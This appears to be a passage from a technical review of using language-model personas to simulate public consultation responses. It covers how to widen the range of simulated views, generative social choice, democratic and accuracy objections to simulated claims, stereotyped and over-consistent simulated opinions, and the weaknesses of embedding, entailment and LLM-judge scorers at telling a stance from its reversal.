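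On half of the questions, the claims expressed a single view whatever the person's traits. For example, the models produced only claims in favour when asked whether a government should have the right to film people in public areas. Here ClaimSim fails even to list the different views people hold.

Elsewhere, the model generated the right view but did not use it. One man in the survey, born in the 1970s, agreed that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. ClaimSim had generated one claim that boys benefit more from university and another that it matters equally for both, but it then answered "disagree" for him. The claims were an adequate list of views that people hold, but they did not help the model identify which one was his.

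### Widening the range of views

Yao studied only the range of views, and tested what widens it. The experiment put 100 open questions from real chatbot users, on topics such as religion, AI ethics and gender politics, to seven models. It combined the personas described earlier, from no persona at all to a 150-word life story, with three forms of interaction: a single answer, a three-round interview with neutral follow-up questions, and a three-round discussion among five personas. After extracting the claims from every response, Yao measured how widely they were spread:

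spread = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of claims

The largest increase in spread came from adding one sentence that named an occupation. On most models, this accounted for more than half of the total gain between no persona and a life story. Adding a name, age, race, gender and city did not consistently help, and it reduced the spread on three of the models. Next, adding details such as education, income, religion and politics changed the average by only 0.004. Adding a life story then gave a modest improvement. In a small blind comparison, human judges found the occupation-only answers broader in 38% of cases and the answers from more detailed personas broader in 29%, but the difference could be due to chance.

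These results concern variety, whereas Park and colleagues measured accuracy when they found that richer personas do better. Both findings can be true, because a detail that rules out claims the person would never make improves accuracy and reduces variety. Yao suggests that a job title alone brings up a wide range of associations, while a fuller profile may push the model towards a stereotype.

Using more personas increased coverage more than describing each one at greater length. When Yao divided the 20 personas into groups of five, 59% to 82% of the kinds of claim in one group had no close match in another. Simpler methods had little effect. The best of them was assigning a personality type, but naming an occupation widened the spread about 2.5 times as much. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives, or raising its randomness setting, did almost nothing.

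Interviews and discussions also produced different views. On average, 79% of the kinds of claim found in one had no close match in the other, compared with about 30% for two random halves of the same output. Yao therefore recommends running both and merging the results. Personas had less effect in discussions. Going from no persona to the fullest one increased the number of distinct kinds of claim by 82% in interviews but by only 15% in discussions, where the simulated participants could read one another's answers and tended to converge.

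Yao calls this kind of diversity necessary but not sufficient for simulating a population. It is necessary because reweighting cannot restore a view that never appears. If no simulated resident says that the driving charge will hurt shops, the estimated share of people with that objection will be zero. It is not sufficient because a simulation can include every view and still get their proportions wrong. In Wang and Siu's study, some agents rejected the audio tool outright, but outright rejection was about 15 times as common among the people.

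A wide spread doesn't guarantee a good list either, because a claim that no real resident would make also increases the spread. Yao had no sample of human answers to the questions, so the experiment can't show how many of the additional claims any real person holds.

### Generative social choice

Real participants can supply the range of views themselves, leaving the model to summarize them. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, proposed a way to do this. Their aim is to reduce many free-text opinions to a short list of statements, called a slate, in which each statement represents an equal share of the participants. The model has two jobs: to write new statements, and to predict how well each participant would say a statement captures their view. With 100 people and five statements, the procedure runs as follows:

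1. The model looks for the statement that would best suit some group of 20 people, judged by the least satisfied of the 20.
2. It predicts everyone's rating of that statement. The 20 people with the highest predicted ratings are now represented, and leave the pool.
3. It repeats both steps with those who remain, until there are five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that, if the model does both jobs perfectly, the slate meets a fairness standard they call balanced justified representation. This standard requires that no group of 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at a level θ or higher while each rating their assigned statement below θ.

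Suppose such a group existed, and consider the first round in which one of its members left the pool. The whole group was still there at the start of that round, so there was a statement that at least 20 people would rate at θ or higher. The procedure chooses the best statement available, so everyone who left in that round must have rated their statement at θ or higher. That includes the member of the group, which contradicts the assumption.

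To see how close a real model comes to perfect predictions, the researchers surveyed 100 Americans about abortion in August 2024. Participants spent a median of 26 minutes writing about their views, then rated how well each of five example statements captured their viewpoint, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). GPT-4o received a participant's written answers and four of the ratings, with the reasons given for them, and predicted the remaining one.

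The model's predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. Given two cases with different real ratings, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It was still right 83.3% of the time when both ratings were of the same statement, so it was doing more than recognizing which statements were popular. It did much better than the demographic simulations, but it also had much better information: the person's own account of their views on the same topic and several examples of how they rate statements about it.

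In the pilot, the procedure produced five statements from the 100 participants' answers. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but accepted it in cases of hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the matches to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

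This is evidence about groups rather than individuals, because the study did not test predictions about any one person. The people whose answers shaped the slate never rated it, and the researchers matched people in the new sample to statements using ratings they had already given. A much simpler method also came close. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the participants' answers and asked it to write a slate in one step, 78 of the new sample gave their statement one of the top two ratings. The full procedure was better at avoiding neglected groups. At most five people shared a complaint of the kind the standard rules out, compared with nine for the simpler slate, though a violation requires 20.

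In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) showed how the guarantee weakens as the model's errors grow. If no prediction is off by more than β points, and the statements the model writes fall at most δ points short of their target ratings, a large enough group can be left up to 2β + δ points worse off than it should be. The prediction error counts twice because a prediction may be too high for the statement a person gets and too low for the one they would have preferred. β is the largest error, so an average error of 0.93 does not mean that β is below 1.

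The follow-up also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, which the procedure divides among as many statements as it needs. The researchers tested the procedure on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its slates averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 on a 1-to-6 scale of how well they represented people. Slates that GPT-4o wrote from the topic alone scored between 2.5 and 3.2. The gap was clear for three of the four datasets, which suggests that people's own words gave the model information it could not supply itself.

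However, GPT-4o gave all of these scores, working from a different prompt, because the researchers could not ask the people who had written the reviews and comments. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues had proposed a check that involves the participants. They would vote on one another's statements alongside the model's slate, and the slate would be adopted only if none of their own statements would better represent a group large enough to deserve its own statement.

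## The case that a simulated claim cannot replace asking the person

People who reject simulation as a replacement for asking usually have two arguments, which are easy to confuse. The first is that a claim is yours only if you made it, so even a perfect simulation's output would not be your claim. The second is that existing simulations guess from group stereotypes and get people wrong. Better models could correct those errors, but they wouldn't answer the first argument.

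### Answering for a claim

A council can question a resident who makes a claim, but it has nobody to question when the claim is simulated. If a resident writes that people who live in the centre should be exempt from the driving charge, the council can ask why, or whether a discount would be enough. The resident may also drop the claim after hearing a better argument.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes this point about model-written text in general. The author argues that readers use text to get at the thinking behind it. People who assert something in public stake some of their reputation on it, and others can learn over time how reliable they are. Readers can also ask them follow-up questions and watch their views develop. The author offers this argument in reply to the view that readers only ever get the text, so two identical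 texts should be worth the same whatever produced them. The essay concludes that nobody should share model-written text as though a person had written it.

Part of this argument rests on the claim that models "as of 2025" lacked a mind that was investigating anything. Several readers disputed that in the comments. One pointed out that a model given a hard enough task will write code, look things up and correct its own mistakes. The author replied that the relevant kind of investigation produces new concepts. The dispute hardly matters for simulated claims, because even if a model did have a mind, a claim it made on the resident's behalf would be the model's testimony rather than the resident's.

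Another comment shows the limit of this argument, which proves that a simulated claim has no authority but leaves open whether it is accurate. The comment compares a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous mathematical conjecture with a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a model turned out to have written both, the number would keep its value, because anyone can check it, but the accounts would lose theirs. A simulated claim can be treated as testimony, like the accounts, or as something to check, like the number. "Residents of the centre should be exempt" is worthless as a statement from the resident if the resident never made it. It may still be right as a prediction of what the resident would say, and the council can check by asking.

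The missing authority matters more in some uses than in others. Respondents to an anonymous poll don't risk their reputations, and usually nobody can go back and question them, so simulating a poll loses less of what the essay values than simulating a public consultation does. A simulated claim can also gain some authority. The author accepts in the comments that the objection is weaker if the person left the text alone because it was right and would have corrected it if it were wrong. Showing the person S1 to S4 and recording which ones they accept would meet that condition, but it requires asking the person.

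A model given new information may not change its answer as the person would. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that other people's opinions influenced models more than the participants those models simulated in 11 of 12 comparisons, significantly so in eight. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found a similar overreaction to news-style messages about federal spending. A message moved real respondents' views on its own subject by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. With ordinary demographic personas, it moved one model's simulated respondents by 0.64 and another's by 0.45. A simulation that matches a person's view today may therefore be a poor guide to their view after they hear new information or other people's opinions.

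### The democratic objection

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, consider proposals to represent voters by predicting their preferences on choices they have not yet faced. They first set aside how well a model would perform and ask whether such uses would advance the values that make people want democracy. They conclude that models should be kept well out of formal decisions. Some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves as well as for the decisions they lead to, and automating them loses that value. People who disagree deeply and have unequal power also need a fair and transparent procedure for settling their differences.

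Lazar and Manuali's view conflicts with the definition that Jarrett and colleagues used for their digital representatives, which counts only the outcome. Suppose simulated residents debate the driving charge and produce exactly the statement that the real residents would have produced. Nothing has been lost under that definition, but for Lazar and Manuali the residents have lost their part in the decision, and making the simulation more accurate would not restore it.

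One reply is that most residents never respond to a consultation, and a simulated voice may be better for them than none. Elected councillors already speak for people who have said nothing, but residents choose those councillors and can vote them out. They have no such control over a model the council picks. The reply is stronger when the simulation isn't used to make decisions. Lazar and Manuali see a good role for models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organize and hold their leaders to account. A council could, for example, use simulated objections to prepare its consultation documents without counting them as responses.

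### Guessing from party

The second argument, unlike the first, starts from accuracy. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested models on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 17,000 Americans. From each respondent's profile, the models predicted whether that person supported each policy. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its abstract gives the number of models as 18, while its table of individual accuracy lists 30. Those in the table range from ones small enough to run on a laptop to commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

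Accuracy alone flatters a model when most people agree, so the researchers also calculated how many errors it avoids compared with always guessing the majority opinion:

proportionate reduction in error = (errors of the majority guess − errors of the model) ÷ errors of the majority guess

The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, matched 72.1% of answers, an error reduction of 0.346 relative to guessing the majority answer. These two figures imply that the majority guess was right 57.3% of the time. In every 100 answers, guessing the majority gets about 43 wrong and the model gets about 28 wrong, which is a real improvement but still misstates more than a quarter of people's opinions.

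The researchers measured how strongly traits such as party, race and age predicted people's real answers and the simulated ones. The models relied heavily on party for every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used the other traits accurately. This distorts estimates for each party more than estimates for the whole sample. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, simulated support for a policy was off by an average of 10 percentage points in the whole sample, 18 among Democrats and 30 among Republicans. The overall error was smaller because errors in different groups partly cancelled out.

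Shor and colleagues also conclude that models do especially badly on rarer groups, such as Black Republicans, but their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo are mixed. The model's average error was 27 points for the 121 Black Republicans and 29 points for White Republicans. However, it picked the correct majority side on only half of the issues for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for White Republicans.

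The same model's answers also varied with the order of the facts in respondents' profiles. The researchers shuffled the order in 200 profiles 100 times, keeping the facts and wording the same. Simulated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now very old, and most of the other models in the study are small or dated, so a defender of simulation can reasonably ask for evidence from newer models.

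### Opinions that fit together too well

A model that guesses from party will also tend to give each simulated person a consistent set of opinions. Political scientists use the term "constraint" for how well a person's opinions predict one another. In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most people's political views are only loosely constrained, and that consistent ideology is concentrated among the politically engaged. Someone's support for lower taxes, for example, is a weak guide to their view of veterans' health care.

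*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. Barrie and Cerina estimated the correlation between every pair of attitudes, using a method suited to answers in a few ordered categories, and summarized the correlations in two ways.

The first summary is the share of variance explained by the first principal component, which is the single scale that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. If every answer followed from a person's place on one left-right line, the share would be 100%. If 52 attitudes were completely unrelated, it would be about 2%. The other summary, effective dependence, uses the determinant of the correlation table, and its usual formula is:

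effective dependence = 1 − det(R)^(1/p)

Here R is the table of correlations and p is the number of attitudes. Effective dependence is 0 when the attitudes are uncorrelated and 1 when at least one follows exactly from the others. Two attitudes with a correlation of 0.8 have an effective dependence of 0.4, and one scale explains 90% of their variance. Adding a second pair with the same correlation, but unrelated to the first, leaves the effective dependence at 0.4 and cuts the share explained by one scale to 45%. Effective dependence therefore detects tightly linked opinions even when a single scale does not capture them all.

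Opinions on one issue predicted opinions on others (constraint) much more strongly in the simulations than among the survey's respondents. Holding the persona's traits constant weakened this relationship far more in the simulations than among respondents, which suggests that the models derived many opinions from the same few demographic facts. The simulations also overemphasized the main dimension of opinion and lacked the secondary patterns found among people. One such pattern would be a group that is left-wing on the economy and conservative on social questions.

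Bang and colleagues found the same problem in newer models. They gave each model the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. The table shows results from one survey, which had 14 questions on subjects including climate, taxes and veterans' care. Each figure is the model's value divided by the human value, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
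|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on different subjects | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the only commercial frontier model of the three, had the worst result on every row. The comparison is not quite even, because it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. Still, the result does not support the hope that the problem will disappear as models become more capable.

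The problem extends beyond party politics. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models on questionnaires that included work performance and engagement at work. The median model's answers varied about half as much as people's. Groups of questions that measure distinct things in people tended to merge into one, so a simulated employee who scored well on one group tended to score well on the others.

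Defenders can reply that surveys are imperfect evidence of belief too. Careless or wavering answers weaken the correlations between people's opinions, so people's real opinions are probably more strongly correlated than surveys show. As a rough correction, dividing by 0.73, the reliability that Park and colleagues cite for questions from the General Social Survey, would raise the human correlations by about 37%. On that survey, Bang and colleagues found that the simulated correlations between subjects were 2.36 times the human ones with Qwen and 3.23 times with Gemma, so noise in people's answers explains only a small part of the gap.

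### Loosening the stereotype

Researchers have tried to make simulated personas less stereotyped by raising the model's randomness setting, adding a life story, and telling the model that real people often hold mixed views. Bang and colleagues found that these methods weakened the excess correlations mainly by making each simulated person answer more randomly. Real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases when asked again ten days later. With these methods, Qwen's simulated respondents switched in about 15% to 18% of cases between two independent answers to the same question.

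Their own method gives each persona lasting individual traits: a level of political engagement, a separate rating of how important each of six broad values is to it, and, if it is not highly engaged, some departures from its party's usual line. For instance, its views on climate might be somewhat more conservative than those of most people who share its politics. After further adjustment to match published survey totals for each party, Qwen's correlations between subjects fell to 1.10 times the human level, and its simulated respondents changed sides in 7.4% of cases.

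However, the method assigns those quirks at random. Adding some Green voters who hate the driving charge makes a simulated town more realistic, but it provides no evidence about which Green voters hate it, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what a particular resident thinks. Bang and colleagues state that they match the structure of a population, not its individual members, and that a simulated public is no substitute for a survey.

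Giving the model real information about the person is a better remedy, though it may help only on related topics. *Beyond Demographics* (2024) used a human survey on 64 topics to group beliefs that go together into nine clusters. Demographics alone did not align the models' opinions with people's. Adding one real belief greatly improved the match on topics in the same cluster, but not on others. So telling a model that someone supports bus lanes might help it predict their view of the driving charge but not their views on schools. An interview covers more topics, which helps to explain Park and colleagues' better results. But even their simulations with interviews and survey answers tied people's attitudes too closely to ideology.

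### Caricature in free text

All these measures need survey answers. For open text, *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposes a measure of caricature, defined as making a subject recognizable (individuation) by overstating the subject's distinguishing features (exaggeration). Being recognizable alone is not a fault, since some groups do hold distinctive views on some topics.

To measure individuation, the researchers had GPT-4 write 100 comments on a topic as a given persona and 100 as simply "a person". They then trained a classifier on the comments' embeddings to distinguish the two sets. If the classifier can't distinguish them, the persona's comments are not a caricature.

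For exaggeration, they also had the model write as the persona with no topic at all. The words that distinguish this text from an ordinary person's comments on the topic define a scale running from topic to persona, and each simulated comment gets a score for where it falls:

exaggeration = (C − D) ÷ (N − D)

C is the average similarity of the simulated comments to the persona end of the scale. D is the same average for "a person" discussing the topic, and N is the same average for the persona with no topic. A score of 0 means the simulated comments resemble anyone's comments on the topic, and a score of 1 means they resemble what the model writes for that persona when given no topic.

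In simulated forum posts, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. When the topic was computers and electronics, for example, GPT-4 had the nonbinary persona write about identity and activism. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so a council would do better to ask simulated residents about a specific exemption than about transport in general.

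A low caricature score does not guarantee that a model portrays a group fairly. When given no topic, GPT-4 had the woman persona enthuse about a new vacuum cleaner, yet that persona scored low. The measure also compares model-written text only with other model-written text, so it can't show how much real members of a group would talk about their identity.

That gap matters for later work that uses the same measure, such as *Who Holds the Pen?* (Lamia, Hossain and Khan, 2025). In that study, GPT-4o described 197 events since 2000, each from the viewpoint of someone directly affected and of someone at a distance. For the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended federal protection for abortion rights, the viewpoints were those of a woman seeking an abortion and a pro-life advocate. Exaggeration averaged 0.458 in the directly affected viewpoints and 0.384 in the distant ones, a moderate difference.

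If the models do exaggerate the people with the most at stake, they distort the views a consultation most needs to get right. But part of the difference may come from the method. A simulated woman seeking an abortion would probably talk about abortion even with no event to discuss, so her comments on the ruling will resemble those she makes without a set topic. A real woman in her position might also dwell on her own situation, and the study has no human accounts for comparison.

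### Personas that a model fills in

Stereotypes can also enter before the simulation starts. Public datasets give people's age, sex and education but often omit their beliefs and ways of life, because these are private or hard to measure. Researchers who want richer personas therefore have a model invent the rest. One persona printed in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* is a liberal, atheist Democrat who taps his feet when concentrating. The habit is harmless, but his politics determine most of his survey answers in advance.

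That paper tested the effect on simulated American presidential elections. The more of each persona the model had written, the further the results moved towards the Democrats. Yao found a different failure, in which extra detail did little to widen the range of opinion. Here the extra detail moved the whole population in one direction, and simulating more people would not cancel the error, because the same model had written all of them.

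The skew affects identity as well as politics. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Rajtmajer and Wilson) compared 1,512 personas from three models with human-written responses and found that the models overemphasized race and overused culturally coded language. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, 2026) reports that several models produced too many non-binary and LGBTQ+ people when building personas with maximum psychoticism, a personality trait associated with hostility and impulsiveness.

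A richer persona helps only if the added information is true of the person. A model given only the information that a resident is a 41-year-old nurse may add that she cares about the environment, then conclude that she supports the driving charge. The model would have made up both the claim and the plausible reason for it.

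## Whether similar wording means the same position

To check a simulated claim about the driving charge against the person's own comment, a researcher has to decide whether the two express the same position. For one person, the researcher can do this by reading them. With a thousand people, and four simulated and four real claims for each, there are 16,000 pairs to judge, so researchers automate the comparison, usually by scoring the similarity of the two sentences' embeddings. This method takes little computation and is repeatable, but the score depends much more on topic and wording than on the position expressed.

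### From a sentence to a score

An embedding model splits a sentence into words and word fragments and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It usually adjusts these lists to reflect the surrounding words, then combines them, often by averaging, into a single list for the whole sentence. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, produces 1,536 numbers per text.

An embedding model's training determines which sentences get similar lists of numbers. Developers typically collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust the model until each text is closer to its partner than to other texts. A search for "driving charge" should find articles both for and against the charge, so this training does little to separate the two positions.

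For two embeddings a and b with n numbers each, the score is:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The score is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The first measures how much a sentence is about driving into the centre, and the second is positive if the sentence favours charging drivers to do so and negative if it opposes charging them. (The numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear meanings.) Let R1, "Driving into the centre should cost money", be (4, 1), and let its reversal, "Driving into the centre should cost nothing", be (4, −1). S2, "Drivers cause the congestion and should bear its cost", supports charging, as R1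 does, but shares few words with it, so let it be (1, 1).

The score for R1 and its reversal is (4 × 4 − 1 × 1) ÷ (√17 × √17), or 0.88. For R1 and S2 it is (4 × 1 + 1 × 1) ÷ (√17 × √2), or 0.86. Each score is the sum of a part from the first number and a part from the second:

| Compared with R1 | Part from topic | Part from stance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reversal of R1 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.88 |
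| S2, which agrees with R1 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.86 |

The stance part correctly favours S2, but the topic part outweighs it.

### Opposite claims in similar words

Real embeddings can rate a comment as closer to one with similar wording than to one with the same stance. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives the example of a comment that something "should be legal" because religion has "no place in politics". A version with similar wording but the opposite stance had a similarity score of 0.87 with the original, while a version with the same stance but different wording scored 0.82.

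*ArguAgent* (2026), a system that groups science students for classroom discussion, found that embeddings could not separate "Objects DO change shape" from "Objects DON'T change shape", and switched to a language model. R2 and S1 in the driving example are likely to cause the same problem. Both concern whether residents of the centre should pay, so their embeddings will probably be close, although nobody could consistently hold both views.

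To measure how often embedding models score similar wording above a shared opinion, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o write two versions of each of 875 statements by participants in real deliberations. The first version kept the opinion but changed the words, and the second reversed the opinion but kept most of the words. A good scorer would place the first version closer to the original, and random guessing would do so half the time. The best of four embedding models got 48.3% of cases right. The others got 26.7%, 8.2% and 6.3%, so they usually placed the reversed opinion closer to the original.

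These are deliberately hard cases, and embeddings do better on ordinary comments. In 11 datasets from online deliberations and opinion surveys, the same four embedding models used only a participant's own text to predict which of two statements that participant had rated higher, and were right 58% to 65% of the time. Participants also approved of the fifth of statements most similar to their own text 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. Blair and colleagues conclude that the embeddings succeed almost entirely because people who agree tend to use similar words. Similar wording may be a weaker sign of agreement for simulated claims, because the language model answers the same question as the person and its claims will share the question's vocabulary whichever side they take.

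### What a score of 0.8 means

Two claims on the same topic have a cosine similarity well above zero even when their meanings differ. *Claim2Vec* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) compares pairs of fact-checked claims. Pairs that made essentially the same claim averaged 0.78. Pairs that did not still averaged 0.58, because the dataset's creators had found them by searching for each claim's nearest neighbours, which tend to share its subject. A simulation could therefore get a score that looks good just by staying on topic.

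The scale also differs between scorers. *MATCHA* (Li, Etoglu and colleagues, 2026) compared several, including its own scorer of the same name. In the table, the agreeing and contradicting pairs come from a standard collection of sentence pairs, and the unrelated pairs are mismatched image captions. BERTScore compares two texts' embeddings word by word, while SimCSE produces sentence embeddings.

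| Scorer | Agreeing pairs | Contradicting pairs | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary sentence embeddings | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| SimCSE | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| MATCHA | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

A score of 0.8 is slightly below the average for a contradiction on BERTScore, but above the average for agreement on the other three. Researchers can't interpret it without knowing how the same scorer rates unrelated pairs, pairs on the same topic and opposed pairs, preferably about the subject of the study. They need the same comparisons to choose a cutoff. Yao's rule, which treats two claims as the same if they score above 0.85, would have merged the "legal" comment with its reversal if Yao's embedding model had scored them as Blair's did.

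Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, turns this kind of calibration into a single number. The test consists of 373 sentences from Quebec statutes in French, each with a small edit that changes its legal force, such as replacing "must" with "may". A scorer rates each sentence against itself, its edited version and an unrelated sentence. The margin is:

margin = (score with itself − score with the edited version) ÷ (score with itself − score with the unrelated sentence)

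A margin of 0 means the edited sentence scores the same as the original, and a margin of 1 means it scores the same as an unrelated sentence. One embedding model, LaBSE, gave average scores of 1.000 to the originals, 0.972 to the edited sentences and 0.292 to unrelated ones, so its margin was 0.028 ÷ 0.708, or about 0.04. The seven embedding-based scorers had margins between 0.022 and 0.039. Even a simple count of shared words did better, at 0.079. Yet all seven scored every original sentence above its edited version, so a test that checked only the ranking would have given them a perfect score.

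### Scorers checked against people

*SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's feedback on student essays with an instructor's, which requires judging whether two comments on an essay make the same point. Two graduate students independently scored 120 pairs of comments from 0 (irrelevant or contradictory) to 4 (nearly equivalent), and their scores had a correlation of 0.76. The researchers then compared automatic scorers with the average of the graduate students' scores.

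| Scorer | Correlation with the average human score |
|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU and chrF) | below 0.1 |
| Two small embedding models and BERTScore | below 0.3 |
| GPT-5 nano as judge | 0.60 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | at most 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judge | 0.81 |

The judges in the table are language models given the same scoring guidelines as the students, a setup commonly called an LLM judge. The smallest judge did worse than the best embedding model. That embedding model reached 0.67 only when the researchers put a phrase before each comment identifying it as an instructor's feedback on a student's paragraph.

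It would be wrong to conclude from 0.81 and 0.76 that the best judges outperform people. The students' correlation compares one person with another, while the judges' correlation compares a model with the average of two people, which contains less random error. If a third student agreed with each of the first two as well as they agreed with each other, that student's expected correlation with their average would be:

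0.757 ÷ √((1 + 0.757) ÷ 2) = 0.81

The best judges therefore did about as well as one more careful student.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to opinions, because all the texts were writing feedback. The scale also gives 0 to both irrelevant and contradictory comments. On the driving charge, S4 (the harm to shops) is unrelated to R2 (the exemption for residents), while S1 contradicts R2. Both would get 0 against R2, although only S1 misrepresents the person.

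### Classifiers of entailment and contradiction

Other scorers test for contradiction directly. A natural language inference classifier takes two sentences and estimates whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither. Baral tested whether two sentences were equivalent by running such a classifier in both directions and keeping the lower entailment score. The margin for this score on the legal edits was 0.67, far above that of any embedding.

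The two-way test is strict. R3, "The money should go to buses", more or less entails S3, "The revenue should fund public services", but S3 does not entail R3. Using the lower of the two scores would treat S3 as a failure even though it is nearly right, while using the higher score would give it full credit despite its vagueness. Researchers have to choose which score to use, or they could report both.

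The classifier also had trouble with simple cases, giving sentences an average entailment score of only 0.78 when compared with themselves. Baral notes that the edits resemble the contrasts used to train such classifiers, so training on similar examples may partly explain the high margin. The test also had no sentences reworded without changing their meaning, which would have shown whether the classifier reacts to any edit or only to changes in meaning.

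Five law students rated how well simplified versions of a separate set of insurance clauses kept the original meaning. The classifier's scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with the students' average ratings. The difference in length between the two texts had a higher correlation, 0.64, because the students deducted points for omissions, which make a text shorter. Scores can therefore correlate fairly well with human ratings while measuring something trivial, so a high correlation like those in the SEFORA study is not enough without a test on reversed claims.

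### Judges and their instructions

An LLM judge's scores had the highest correlation with the law students' ratings, 0.76, but it scored reversals too leniently. It gave a legal sentence 10 out of 10 when compared with itself and 1.06 when compared with an unrelated sentence. The edited versions, which changed the law, still averaged 6.69.

Baral traces much of this leniency to the instructions, which told the judge to deduct a point for each legal error, so a complete reversal could count as just one error. With the same model, the margin rose from 0.42 under the detailed instructions to 0.69 under a bare instruction without the list of error types. The score also depended on the direction of the change. Replacing "must" with "may" lowered it to 4.72, while replacing "may" with "must" left it at 8.02. A judge of opinions might likewise treat some reversals as more serious than others, so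 researchers should test it on reversals in both directions.

Most evidence on how well judges handle arguments in general is old. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that included identifying an argument's stance, rating the similarity of two arguments and matching arguments to key points. With a few examples in the prompt, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) on this group of tasks was 0.486. Most of the models dated from 2024 and 2025 and several were small, so current judges probably do better.

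Contradictions can also have a score of their own. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) has a language model compare an answer with a list of reference points, and computes:

penalty = total weight of the points the answer contradicts ÷ total weight of all points

In the driving example, the reference points are the stated claims R1 to R3. If they have equal weight, S1's contradiction of R2 gives a penalty of 1/3. If R2 counts double because the exemption matters most to the person, the penalty is 2/4. S4 contradicts none of the three, so it doesn't add to the penalty. Reporting this penalty next to a similarity score would show whether a simulation left out the person's view or stated the opposite, provided the judge recognizes the contradictions.

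### Training a scorer on contradictions

Embeddings remain attractive because they are much cheaper than running a judge on every pair, so several groups have tried to make them respond to contradiction. Li and colleagues trained MATCHA on sets of three texts: a reference, one that agrees with it and one that contradicts it. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = max(0, 1 + similarity to the contradicting text − similarity to the agreeing text)

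If the agreeing text scores 0.7 and the contradicting one 0.6, the loss is 0.9. It falls to zero only when the two scores are a full point apart.

The training worked. In the earlier table, contradictions average −0.10 and agreements 0.65. Li and colleagues also had eight people rate the similarity of sentence pairs. MATCHA's agreement with their ratings was 0.45, compared with 0.25 for SimCSE and 0.08 for BERTScore. These figures are concordance correlations, which are high only when scores match the ratings in scale as well as order, so BERTScore's narrow range lowers its result considerably. MATCHA did best in this comparison, but 0.45 is still modest. It also gives contradictory and unrelated texts similarly low scores, so a low score does not show whether a simulated claim contradicts the person's real view or is unrelated to it. Its tests covered English texts such as image captions,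 summaries and factual statements, but not people's opinions about policy.

Blair and colleagues did test opinions. They trained embedding models on artificial examples in which one statement shared the original's opinion and another shared its wording. The best model's accuracy rose from 48.3% to 80.0% on the hard cases, but only from 65.2% to 68.6% on real participants' preferences. On the "legal" comment, the retrained model correctly scored the reworded version above the reversed one, but only by 0.81 to 0.79.

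A simpler method did better. It left the original embeddings unchanged and used participants' votes on each topic to learn which combinations of the embeddings' numbers mattered for that topic. Accuracy on real preferences rose to 77.6%, and the two versions of the "legal" comment scored 0.99 and −0.74. The original embeddings evidently contained the information about stance, but ordinary cosine similarity gave it too little weight. The method needs real people's votes on the same topic, though about 50 comparisons were enough to beat the retrained model. It also predicts which statements a person will prefer, and these can make a different claim from the person's own.

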